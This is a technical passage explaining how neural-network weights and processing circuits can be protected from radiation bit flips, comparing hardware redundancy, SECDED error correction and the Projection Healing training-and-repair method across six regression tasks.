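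Particles also strike the circuits that use the weights. In earlier beam tests, some failures appeared to come from registers or control logic while the stored weights were intact. Tedeschi and colleagues designed an AI accelerator for satellites that protects both the memory and these circuits. It uses error correction for memory, three copies of the control logic and two copies of the arithmetic circuits, which perform each calculation at slightly different times. In simulated faults, this reduced incorrect runs by 96%, but it made the chip design 15% larger and cut speed and energy efficiency by about half. For less critical work, the two arithmetic units can run separate calculations, which limits the loss of speed to 5%.

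Copying hardware also adds weight and uses more power, which can shorten a drone's flight. Wan and colleagues estimated that three copies of the computing hardware would shorten the safe flight distance of a small DJI Spark by 88% compared with their range check, and that of another drone by 9%. Storing three copies of a few kilobytes of network weights, by contrast, would not make a drone noticeably heavier.

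Faults in logic are a reason to protect other parts of the system as well as the weights. Fault-aware training cannot restart a frozen processor, but it can help with small arithmetic errors if the training includes them.

### Repairing weights while the network runs

Ma and Bloom (October 2026) combined training and repair for devices without ECC. Their method, Projection Healing, trains the network so that the undamaged weights contain enough information to estimate a damaged one.

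One training method adds a penalty to the loss that pushes each row of weights (all the weights entering one neuron) towards a mixture of 32 fixed wave patterns. A row of 200 weights can then vary far less than 200 independent numbers could, so a damaged weight stands out. Further penalties discourage changes in the network's predictions when a block of inputs or weights is set to zero or a block of weights changes sign.

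While the network runs, the repair takes four steps:

1. Approximate the row with the wave patterns.
2. Score each weight by its squared distance from the approximation, divided by the square of the largest value in the row.
3. If the highest score is above 0.18 and more than twice the average, set aside the weights with scores above about 0.35.
4. Approximate the row again from the remaining weights and use the result to fill the gaps.

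For example, a row of four weights, 10, 10, 10, 10, can be approximated with a single pattern, a constant row. If a sign-bit flip turns the third weight into −118, the constant approximation is the average, −22. The damaged weight scores 96² / 118² = 0.66 and the others score 0.07, so the program replaces the damaged weight with zero. The new average, 7.5, then fills that position, and the repaired row is 10, 10, 7.5, 10.

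The repair is approximate, and the method misses smaller errors. If the weights are all 60 and flipping bit 6 turns one into 124, the score is 0.15, which is too low to trigger a repair. In the trained networks, the method detected about 77% of sign-bit flips but only 4% of flips in bit 6, after allowing for false alarms. It also applies the same procedure to the neurons' sums, which reduces some of the damage from flips it missed in the weights.

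Ma and Bloom tested the method on six tasks in which a network with eight-bit weights predicts one number:

- the price of houses in California
- the output of a standard artificial formula
- the redshift of galaxies, a measure of their distance
- the remaining life of a jet engine
- the heat flow at which boiling in a reactor tube becomes dangerous
- the momentum of particle jets

They trained eight networks per task and simulated 400 random sets of bursts at each level of damage. The next table shows how many times longer a protected network could run before a reload than an unprotected one, for three limits on added error. The figures are medians across the six tasks.

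| Permitted rise in error | Interleaved SECDED | Training and repair |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.62 | 2.04 |
| 10% | 1.43 | 2.06 |
| 50% | 1.07 | 1.96 |

SECDED works better than training and repair when damage is light. With up to 1% of bits wrong, its median extra error was 0.49 times the unprotected network's, compared with 0.76 times for training and repair. Over the full range of damage, SECDED's figure was 0.99, because it cannot correct words that contain several errors, and the figure for training and repair was 0.72.

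The comparison also depends on how often one strike flips several bits. When a third of strikes did, training and repair lasted 1.16 times as long as SECDED at the 5% limit, but when only 10% did, they lasted 0.75 times as long. The 13% in Wang and colleagues' fault pattern is close to the 10% case, which favours SECDED. The simulation also let damage build up and then applied SECDED once, whereas in a working system, scrubbing would correct single flips every day and a detected double error could trigger a reload.

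Much of the gain comes from training. The repair reduced the extra error by 23% on average compared with the same finished networks with the repair switched off. But the full method was only 14% better than networks given only fault-aware training, without the wave-pattern penalty, and there was no difference on galaxy redshifts.

The training penalty raises error even without faults. The median increase was 0.3%, but on the boiling task it was 11.8%, so an operator who allows at most 5% more error than the ordinary network makes could not use the method there. The repair also can't simply be added to an existing network, because without the penalty on the weights it damaged healthy rows and made the error worse than with no protection.

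The repair needs little extra permanent memory but a lot of extra arithmetic. In a network that handles one input at a time, repairing the neurons' sums on every run and the weights once every 256 runs raises the number of multiplications to about 2.5 times the number without repair. Repairing the weights on every run too would raise it to about 130 times. The fault tests did not include repeated repairs of the stored weights.

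The method partly suits small controllers. On the house-price task, a version with about 7,900 parameters and 32 or 16 patterns still had 41% to 46% less extra error than an unprotected one. But the weight repair never acted on the first layer of the six main networks, which had only five to 21 inputs. With so many patterns available, almost any short row of weights fits, so no weight stands out. The first layer of a controller with eight sensors would also go unrepaired.

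At the reference rate, the unprotected network for the boiling task would take 1.7 years to reach 5% added error, and the jet engine network would take 64 years. Reloading the weights once a day would keep both far below that limit. In a reactor core, Ma and Bloom estimate that a tenth of all bits would flip within a second, so doubling the time it takes to reach the limit would gain a fraction of a second. The method makes the most sense between these extremes, where flips are frequent and a clean copy of the weights is hard to reach.

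None of the six tasks involves a machine that responds to the network's output. An approximate repair might work better in a control loop than it did in these tests, because the one-weight robot stays upright with a wide range of weights. But the repair also flagged about 9% of healthy rows, and a small unnecessary change at every step could make a controller less precise. Testing this would require running the repaired network with a simulated machine.
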